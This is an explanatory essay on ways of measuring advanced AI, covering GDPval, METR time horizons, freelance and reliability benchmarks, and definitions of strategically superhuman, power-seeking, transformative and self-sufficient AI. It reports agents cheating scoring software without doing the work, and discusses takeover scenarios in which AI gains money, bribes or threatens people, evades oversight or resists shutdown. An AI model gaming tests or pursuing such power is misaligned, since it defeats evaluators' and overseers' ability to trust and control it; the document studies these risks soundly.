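There is no agreed way to apply the Charter's definition, so the nearest evidence comes from tests that give AI systems work that people are paid to do. OpenAI built one called GDPval, after gross domestic product. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total earnings among those in which at least 60 per cent of the work is digital. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.

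Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task is a request for a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a technical drawing, and often comes with files to read. The median task in a public subset of 220 takes a professional about five hours, and the longest takes 100 hours.

Other professionals from the same occupation graded the public subset by ranking unlabelled work by people and AI systems. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6 per cent of its comparisons with the human work. GPT-5 was more accurate, but Claude's documents and slides looked better. OpenAI has since reported higher results for newer models, including 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

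Small differences between models are hard to interpret for two reasons. Two human graders agreed only 71 per cent of the time, and the comparison was not completely blind because the models' outputs had recognisable features. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A grader who disliked or admired AI could have acted on these clues.

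Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated whether the models would save a professional any time. They assumed that the professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the whole task if it is not good enough. The expected time is then

T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's working time, R is the time needed to review its work, w is its win rate and H is the time a professional needs to do the task alone. The averages were 109 minutes for R and 404 minutes for H. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and had a win rate of 39 per cent, which gives

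T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as a professional but saved only 11 per cent of the professional's time. The table shows the same calculation for older models, where a figure above 1 means that the model saved time.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Speed of the model alone | Speed with review and repair | Cost advantage with review and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
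| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 327× | 0.87× | 0.90× |
| o4-mini | 29.1 | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2 | 161× | 1.08× | 1.13× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0 | 90× | 1.12× | 1.18× |

GPT-4o was the fastest model but would have wasted its user's time. The calculation underrates the models in one respect, because people can often repair a flawed draft without starting again. It also leaves out the damage from disastrous mistakes, which would count against the models.

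It also helps in assessing the Charter's requirement of autonomy. If a model with GPT-5's speed had a win rate of 83 per cent, the total time would fall to about 182 minutes, including 109 minutes for the professional to check the work. Saving more time would then depend mainly on whether anyone trusted the model enough to skip the review.

### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects that clients had already bought from freelancers, in fields such as product animation, architecture, game design and data analysis. The projects had taken a person about 29 hours on average. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, ran the study. Its senior authors included Hendrycks, who led the attempt to score AGI out of 100.

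An AI agent received the client's brief and files and had to produce everything the freelancer had delivered. Human evaluators compared the two versions and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. GPT-5, which had won 39 per cent of its comparisons on GDPval, was among the systems tested and so did no better than that. Agents have improved considerably since then, so the figure is not an estimate of what they can do now. The gap between the two results is still informative because both concern the same model at around the same time.

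Part of the explanation is how people specify the tasks. A GDPval request contains the full context, often including where to find the data and how to format the result. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to an average of 42 per cent of their original length, so that GPT-5 had to work out these details itself. It did worse, mainly because it struggled to find the missing context. Freelance briefs are more likely to leave things out, since freelancers know what clients in their trade usually expect.

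On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer. A large project gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that spoils the whole project. If failures were independent, an agent that did each of ten parts acceptably 70 per cent of the time would complete only 2.8 per cent of such projects.

The gap is probably wider because many freelance projects end in an animation, a three-dimensional model or a game, which an agent has to look at or play to check. GPT-5 made visual errors even in ordinary office files. At first, over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86 per cent of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. When a longer prompt told it to turn its documents into images and inspect them, the squares disappeared, but 64 per cent of the PowerPoint files still had egregious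 errors.

GDPval seems to set a higher standard than clients do, because a model can lose a comparison with work that a client would still accept. Other professionals reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost and rated about 29 per cent of its work on them as bad or catastrophic. GPT-5 lost at most 61 per cent of comparisons, so no more than about 18 per cent of all its work was that poor. If GDPval had counted acceptable work instead of wins, GPT-5 might have scored around 80 per cent. The low score on freelance projects must therefore come mostly from the projects themselves.

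GDPval is the better test of "outperform" in the Charter, because it compares an AI system's work directly with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index is a better test of "highly autonomous", because nobody repairs the system's work. Neither test covers "most economically valuable work". GDPval includes 44 of the 831 occupations for which Patwardhan and colleagues calculated total wages. It also leaves out physical work, communication between people, specialist commercial software, and tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge. Winning every comparison would show that a system can produce excellent documents when someone else decides what they should contain.

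### Whether money is a good measure

The best argument for an economic standard is that it measures whether a system is useful. A system that does well on puzzles may be unable to do anything people want, whereas a customer who pays for a finished design has found it useful. Paid work also draws on many abilities at once, so nobody has to decide in advance whether to test particular ones, such as rhythm or working memory. AI researchers did not design the work to be easy or hard for machines. Because clients' needs keep changing, a developer cannot prepare for the whole economy as it might for a published set of questions.

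However, sales and profits depend on much more than a system's ability. Suppose two countries have the same AI system, but one requires a qualified pharmacist to approve every prescription. The system might take over very little of the work there and most of it in the other country. Profits also depend on competition. A company with the only such system could charge high prices and reach $100 billion in profit, but if five rivals released equally good systems, prices would fall and perhaps none of the companies would reach that figure. Under the reported contract terms, the same technology could therefore count as AGI in one market but not in another.

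Adoption is also slow. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. They therefore regard adoption and growth figures as lagging indicators, and built GDPval to measure ability before firms put it to use. This is sensible, but it gives up some of the advantage of an economic standard, because no client bought the work that the models produced for GDPval and no firm had to live with the consequences of using it.

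The Remote Labor Index uses projects that real clients paid for, but evaluators stand in for those clients when judging the AI system's version. Researchers could get closer to actual use by letting AI agents compete for new jobs or run a shop, but they would then have to separate the agent's ability from its price, reputation and luck.

A measure based on money also leaves out abilities that people use without pay. If wages are the measure, comforting a frightened child at night is economically valuable work when a nanny does it but not when a parent does. Looking after an elderly relative or settling a quarrel between friends doesn't count either. Among paid jobs, an hour of a lawyer's time counts several times as much as an hour of a carer's, although caring may be harder for a machine. These are serious objections if AGI is supposed to match the range of human abilities, but they matter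 much less for the Microsoft contract, where the definition was needed to determine when the payments would stop.

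## How long and how reliably AI can work on a task

Models did worse on GDPval as the tasks got longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, bases a measure of ability on the same pattern. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that the measure uses task length because AI agents often seemed to have the skills for each step of a job but struggled to string many steps together.

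A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long a model spends working on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of its results.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first pays skilled people in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results for 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). About four people usually tried each task. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR used an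 expert's estimate because it had no valid times, for instance when too few people succeeded.

An AI agent then tries every task six times with the same instructions, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR picks the harness for each model after some trials on a separate set of tasks. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

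ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time a human takes, in minutes. The number α reflects the model's overall ability, and β is how much the left-hand side, known as the log odds, falls each time t doubles. The log odds are 0 when p is 50 per cent and about 1.386 when p is 80 per cent. The two time horizons are the values of t at which the log odds reach those levels.

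### What two horizons reveal about Claude Opus 4.5

On its original set of tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. These two points are enough to recover the slope:

β = 1.386 / log₂(289 / 27) = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.405.

For a task that takes a person one hour, the log odds are

0.405 × log₂(289 / 60) ≈ 0.92,

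which corresponds to a success rate of about 71 per cent. The same curve gives the longest task that the model could do at other levels of reliability.

| Success rate | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The last row is an unreliable extrapolation. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons because estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

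Opus 4.5's 80 per cent horizon is about one eleventh of its 50 per cent horizon. The ratio was about one fifth for the models in the first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and at that ratio Opus 4.5's 80 per cent horizon would be 58 minutes. Its success rate therefore falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer. It completes some very long tasks but fails one in five tasks that take a person just under half an hour.

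The 27-minute figure is less precise than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so in that range a small change in a model's success rate can move its 80 per cent horizon by many minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

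A model with a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of a given length may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for some two-hour jobs. Trying again would help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

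### The trend in time horizons

METR originally found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) released a revised suite of tasks in January. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the revised suite, compared with 165 days on the original. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent and Opus 4.5's by 11 per cent, though neither model had changed. METR extended the suite again in November. The estimates in the table come from all three versions, so they give only a rough picture of progress.

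| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Revised |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes | Original |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | Original |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Revised |
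| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | Extended |

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes the figure for Astra from The Information and gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give METR's own account of the extended suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

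The doubling time is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. This error would not affect the doubling time, because it multiplies every horizon by the same number. The doubling time could be wrong if more skilled people tended to do the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

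*How to game the METR plot* argues that the logistic formula produces steady exponential growth almost automatically. This seems too strong, because the formula does not use release dates, so the line would flatten if new models stopped solving longer tasks. A better point in the paper is that developers are trying to improve models at this kind of task, so horizons may be growing faster than ability at work that developers care about less.

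### Long tasks and cheating

The tasks in METR's original study took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half. METR first estimated this length at about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6 to nearly 98 hours, according to Aigazine, an AI news site. METR later corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the revised task suite.

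Another difficulty is that agents sometimes cheat by satisfying the scoring software without doing the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, and several people review the suspicious ones and decide whether to change the score. In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol three estimates, depending on how it treated the cheating, and did not consider the figures robust.

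An invented example shows how much the treatment of cheating can matter. Suppose a model makes 60 attempts at eight-hour tasks, solving 24 honestly, failing 18 and cheating on 18. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40 per cent, and a curve with the same slope as Opus 4.5's would give a horizon of 4 hours. Leaving out the cheating runs raises the success rate to 57 per cent and the horizon to 13 hours. Counting them as successes gives 70 per cent and 34 hours.

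An employer would usually want to count cheating as failure, since nobody did the work. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model's ability. This matters to METR, which wants to find out what dangerous things a model could do as well as how useful it is.

### Humanity's First Exam

If Opus 4.5's curve held for every kind of task, the model would succeed 99 per cent of the time on anything a person can do in seven seconds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of very easy questions that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

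The exam has 544 prompts, in 136 families of four closely related prompts each. A model attempts each prompt four times, and under the strictest score it passes a family only if all 16 answers are correct. Models cannot use tools during the exam, so the harness has little influence on the results.

The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single attempt. On the strict score they averaged 85.8 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest with 92.4 per cent, failing about one family in thirteen. All five scored 100 per cent on a lenient measure that allows several attempts, so they could answer the questions but did not always do so.

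A model that was right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 61 per cent of the families (0.97 to the sixteenth power). The best models did much better, so their errors must cluster in particular families. As with GPT-5's results on METR's tasks, a user who knew the weak spots could avoid many of the failures. Errors in visual perception account for 73 per cent of the wrong answers across all the models. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols.

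Kelly and colleagues looked for easy questions that models get wrong. They began with embarrassing errors that people had shared on social media, then wrote new prompts and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. The failure also had to look absurd to a human reader. The results therefore do not show how often models fail at easy questions in general, and the general failure rate is probably lower.

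The strict score is demanding for people too. Someone who made a careless slip on one question in a hundred would pass about 85 per cent of the families, roughly the average for the best five models. Comparing the reliability of people and models would therefore mean giving people all 16 questions too. The exam is useful to a firm that wants to run a process without supervision, since one mistake in a hundred may be too many when nobody is there to catch it. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes for new tasks that leading models fail.

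### From long tasks to human-level ability

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that people often share METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. METR rejects the idea that a model with an eight-hour horizon could do every job. Most of its tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and it expects horizons for other economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. It also compares the models with people who are new to a project, such as freelancers, so an employee who already knows the code and the customers might do an eight-hour task much faster.

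METR's third reason is that most jobs involve other people and goals that software cannot score. METR's tasks, by contrast, have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In its earlier studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. For example, a program can pass every test and still be too badly organised to use.

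OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives some idea of the difference this makes in the company's own research. It estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Applying METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a 50 per cent horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These are crude estimates, each based on only two points, but both are far below the working week that Astra reached on METR's suite.

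In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that charts like METR's badly misrepresent both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. He is persuasive about what AI can do now, but the evidence on growth is more mixed. He finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, but the rough 50 per cent estimates above double about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

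METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because software can check the answers, but they have no equally easy way to check whether a research idea is good.

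Models can still speed up research without having good judgement of their own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an assessment of Anthropic's work that METR published earlier in November. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, used largely as a research assistant. Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

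Length is also only one kind of difficulty. METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they are repetitive, so it would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It prefers tasks like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. But a short task can be hard too. The board of the ferry company in the opening section might spend an afternoon deciding whether to order a ship. METR's scale would count that decision as a task of a few hours, but nobody could score it for years. Trials that put an AI system in charge of a business for months come closer to testing this kind of decision.

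## Defining AI that outdoes the best human groups at strategy

Most tests and definitions so far either leave out decisions like the ferry company's or treat them as a small part of a wider ability. One exception is *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, which a user called benwr posted in early 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. benwr wanted to identify the point at which humanity would have "lost the game" to AI agents, and proposed watching for "strategically superhuman AI agents", meaning agents that are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action.

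Strategic skill in this sense is a broad set of abilities, which world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen tend to have. It depends on circumstances, but at present it includes at least the following:

- modelling and predicting the world in some broad domain, especially individual people and groups;
- social skills, such as persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition-building;
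- planning and gaining resources over several years, and changing the plan as the situation changes.

The ferry company needs all three skills. It has to predict whether its rival will match a fare cut, persuade the crew's union to accept a new timetable, and raise money for a ship it may later have to sell. Predicting a strike accurately helps the company little if it can't negotiate. Researchers have mostly tested these skills separately, by having AI systems answer forecasting questions, negotiate, or run small businesses.

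*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has a similar list of abilities that could undermine human control. It includes planning, persuasion, and earning or seizing money and computing power, and adds evading oversight, carrying out cyber attacks and doing AI research. These additions offer other routes to power. An agent that could steal computing power by hacking, for example, might not need to win over partners as a less technical agent would.

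### Why the threshold may differ from AGI

The argument in benwr's post has four steps:

1. Definitions of AGI require abilities that have little to do with gaining power, such as solving a Rubik's Cube by hand.
2. A system with enough strategic ability can pay or persuade people to do what it cannot do itself.
3. A system could therefore become powerful enough to escape human control without meeting a definition of AGI.
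4. People worried about losing control should therefore watch strategic ability, which may reach a dangerous level before AGI or separately from it.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the definition. The Rubik's Cube doesn't count against a definition limited to computer work, such as Brockman's. However, Hendrycks and colleagues' score includes recognising rhymes and drawing circles quickly with a mouse, and a system could presumably run a company without being able to do either. If AI turns out to be the "strange intelligence" that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect, it is more likely to gain strategic and general ability at different times, but either could come first.

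The second premise has limits. A system can hire a translator because translators sell their work and other people can check it. Hiring helps less when the system cannot judge the result, and choosing whom to trust with a decision is a strategic skill. Workers can also refuse, resign or call the police. The premise is most plausible for a system that is strong in all three components and lacks only ordinary skills.

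The author accepts that an AGI better than the best human in every domain would have strategic ability, but notes that it would also have irrelevant abilities, which might be harder to build. Even this system might not match the best groups, since a brilliant individual can lose to a well-run company. A system that improved itself recursively and very quickly would have to learn about people almost entirely without dealing with them in real time. The author thinks it possible in principle, though not plausible, that this would keep it from becoming superhuman at strategy.

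A bolder claim is that existential risks from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, will not arise before agents with human-level strategic ability exist, but probably will soon afterwards. To build such agents safely, people would have to give them goals compatible with human interests or understand and limit their capabilities with increasing accuracy. If someone created one with neither safeguard, benwr would consider humanity to have lost that day, even though people might live on for a time with little control over events.

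The claim about timing does not cover every way of losing control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, where AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss, where people rely too heavily on AI for important decisions. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), competition and trust in AI can lead people to delegate decisions that then become too complex or opaque to oversee. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example by relying on AI recommendations about whether to use military force. Passive loss does not require an AI system that can build a coalition or plan for years. The LessWrong post is only about agents, so leaving out passive loss isn't a mistake, but a government that watched only for superhuman strategists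 would miss it.

### The same agent on a laptop and with $10 billion

Ozzie Gooen, who develops tools for analysing decisions, questioned the claim about losing in a comment on the post. He imagined a small agent on his laptop with neither safeguard and little money, and assumed humanity would not have lost. The author replied that the definition concerns strategic action, which depends on an agent's situation as well as its reasoning, so an agent inside a perfect simulation with no effect on the outside world would have no strategic power. Gooen was still unsure about the definition, but agreed that a system with better strategy than humans and, say, $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage.

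Suppose the same agent is in both situations and reasons better than any ferry company's board. On the laptop, with $1,000, it can write an excellent plan for beating the rival but cannot carry it out. With $10 billion, it could buy the rival, lease the berths and hire people to run the ships. Its reasoning is the same, but it has far more situated power, which is the ability to act on its plans in its actual circumstances. Even so, it might not match the most powerful human groups. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI alone exceeded $10 billion, and governments have armies and courts.

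A test of the model alone therefore cannot show whether an agent is strategically superhuman in this sense. Giving the agent more money could change the answer without any change to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly treats the deployment environment as a separate condition for loss of control, because people must deploy the system where it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to cause harm. Developers would still want to test the model's reasoning first, since it would be safer to discover superhuman strategic ability before giving the agent money.

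If the agent is good at gaining resources, the laptop is only a temporary safeguard. Turning $1,000 into $10 billion takes about 23 doublings. An agent that doubled its money every year would need about 23 years, giving people plenty of time to notice. One that doubled it every month would need just under two years, although its trades would probably attract attention well before then.

### Whether people could keep ahead

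Another commenter on the post objected that the standard moves. As AI helps people, the best human groups get better at strategy, so an agent might never overtake them however powerful AI became. The author accepted a moving standard because human strategic capacity changes anyway, as it did when crowdfunding made new kinds of coordination possible. The commenter replied that keeping people ahead of AI would then seem the most obvious way to avoid losing. The author thought this possible in principle but had more hope in other approaches, because AI systems could use many of the same aids. Brain-computer interfaces and genetically enhanced children would be exceptions.

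The LessWrong reply draws on Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which imagines that AI with goals of its own controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 per cent. If people formed 99 groups, each as good as the AI at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, which would still have only about 1 per cent. Christiano used the argument as a reason for hope. The reply reverses the roles, with AI systems copying people.

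Copying alone would not let AI overtake people, because people start with nearly everything and copying only keeps the two sides equally effective. AI would also need an advantage that people could not copy. Speed might be one, because people who check every decision will act more slowly than an agent that checks nothing. Some researchers are trying to make people more effective. Forethought's page on Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research consultant, lists 2026 design sketches for tools to improve strategic awareness and coordination.

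### How much good strategy is worth

Gooen doubts that an advantage in strategy would quickly lead to power. His essay *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025) is about AI systems that analyse big questions and give advice. He guesses that a 20 per cent improvement in a company's big-picture strategy might raise its profits by only 0.5 per cent. Companies often do well because they have a monopoly or get a long list of details right. When leaders make a bad decision, someone has often already recommended a better one, but conflicts of interest or stubbornness prevented it.

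Gooen also expects strategic ability to arrive gradually, as driver assistance came before self-driving cars. One reader feared that strategy might be the last step before AI could take over the world. Gooen suggested in reply that narrow training could bring many of the expected gains in other ways. For instance, a system that writes large programs may need better memory more than better strategy. Other systems might make a lot of money from coding or finance while having poor judgement elsewhere.

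Gooen's figures are guesses, and they concern advice, which is only part of what the LessWrong definition covers. A stubborn manager can ignore an adviser, but an agent that runs the company and negotiates its own deals doesn't need to persuade a manager. A small advantage can also grow. Gooen imagines that a strategist who was 10 per cent better might make a firm 5 per cent more effective each year, which would double its effectiveness in about 14 years, still slowly enough for rivals to respond.

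The advantage could disappear if rivals used the same AI. *Mean Articulation Machines*, an article about language models and business strategy, quotes a 1991 description of a value-creating strategy that no current or potential competitor is also carrying out. If both ferry companies cut fares on the same model's advice, neither would gain an advantage over the other.

The LessWrong post acknowledges that "strategically superhuman" is as vague as other milestones, but says it gets closer to the central problem. Much of the vagueness comes from the comparison with the best groups. Nobody has a reliable ranking of companies, armies and governments by strategic skill, and their success also depends on luck and size. A contest between an agent and a human group with equal resources would test skill. If each side kept the resources it already has, the contest would test power instead, and a mediocre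 strategist with a large army could win. The definition requires the agent to win with existing resources, but only the equal-resources contest is practical to run. Gooen suggests testing strategic reasoning with forecasts and games such as Civilization 5, or by having AI systems predict what particular experts would conclude after deliberation.

### Strategic awareness

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) had already described dangerous systems without requiring them to be AGI. The systems he worries about make and carry out plans, have strategic awareness, and outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as science, engineering, hacking, persuasion or political strategy. A system has strategic awareness if it plans using models of the world that represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would happen if it gained or kept power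 over people and its surroundings.

As a rough guide, a strategically aware agent can predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it uses this knowledge in its plans. The Go program AlphaGo makes plans, but its model of the world covers only the Go board. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a more basic precondition, that the system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or deployment.

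This is a much lower standard than superhuman strategy. An agent could understand the value of power and be bad at getting it, just as a beginner at chess can know what checkmate is and be bad at achieving it. The agent on the laptop could be strategically aware too, because Carlsmith does not require an agent to have any particular opportunities to act. A superhuman hacker with an ordinary grasp of strategy could meet all his conditions and fall well short of the best human groups at strategy. He deliberately included some systems that might be too weak to threaten anyone, because he had never come across a threshold of ability that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubted that there was one. The hacker is a reason to doubt that superhuman strategy is necessary for danger.

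### Transformative AI

AI can also be defined by its effects rather than its abilities. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This includes AI that speeds up science enormously but lacks many human abilities, so a system could be transformative without being able to persuade or outmanoeuvre anyone.

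*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what would count as comparable to the industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser says readers often imagine too small a change. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment over recorded history and found that they changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

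Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of total wages worldwide in 2016, unaided and at a similar cost to human workers. Or it could be the main driver of the transition, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon. Fixing the year avoids the problem that changing prices cause for the definition in OpenAI's Charter. Therule about jobs and wages also concerns what AI can do, so in principle a tester could check it before the economy changed. The simpler definition doesn't allow such an early check. As Carlsmith notes, AI that disempowered everyone would count as transformative, but that is the outcome he is trying to predict.

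### A self-sufficient AI population

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone that is easier to picture, a self-sufficient AI population. She defines this as a set of AI systems, with the machinery they depend on, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build the robots that do all this. In Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter where she first published the idea, she explains that the milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. A system able to run a power station might fail the test because people still did the maintenance.

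Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they disagree mainly about physical work. Lee expects robots to remain expensive to repair and worse than people at handling objects, and points out that much of what chip workers know is not in any textbook. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, and expects companies to train AI on valuable factory work.

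AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too, but Cotra thinks they could take over the world earlier and leave people alive to do essential physical work. She therefore wants to track how many people AI systems still need, and guesses that the number is now tens of millions. If it fell to thousands, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough to sustain them.

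Her question adds a number to the LessWrong argument that a system can hire or persuade people to do what it can't. Lee can imagine an AI model running a society through workers who wear cameras and take instructions through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks it would need tens of millions of workers and hopes they would not tolerate it. An agent might bribe or threaten a thousand people in secret, but it would have to govern tens of millions to keep them working.

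## AI systems in charge of a business

In Lee's scenario, an AI model runs a society by telling human workers what to do. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has tried something similar on a tiny scale by putting AI agents in charge of vending machines, a shop and a café. Running even a small business requires all three parts of strategic skill in the LessWrong definition, because it involves predicting what people will buy, dealing with suppliers and staff, and planning months ahead.

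The goals of a business often conflict. Generous leave keeps staff happy, but it can mean nobody is available to open the shop. Early choices also limit later ones, since money spent on stock can't be used for anything else until the stock sells. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper about one of the newer tests, contrasts benchmarks that end once an agent completes a task or transaction with selling, where decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards.

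Feedback is also late and noisy. Suppose a café sells an average of ten coffees a day and a price rise would cut this to nine. If customers arrive independently, daily sales vary by about three cups by chance. The owner would have to try each price for about 11 weeks before the difference was twice its standard error, and by then the weather and the competition might have changed.

### The simulated vending machine

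*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a paper by the founders of Andon Labs, describes a simulated vending machine business in which each task is simple but the agent has to keep working for months. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It looks up products online, emails wholesalers and orders stock, which arrives a few days later. A second AI agent stands in for a human helper who fills the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices. The main agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes and search them.

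GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using information about real firms. A formula calculates customers' purchases from the price, the day, the month, the weather and the variety on offer. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes unsold stock at its wholesale price.

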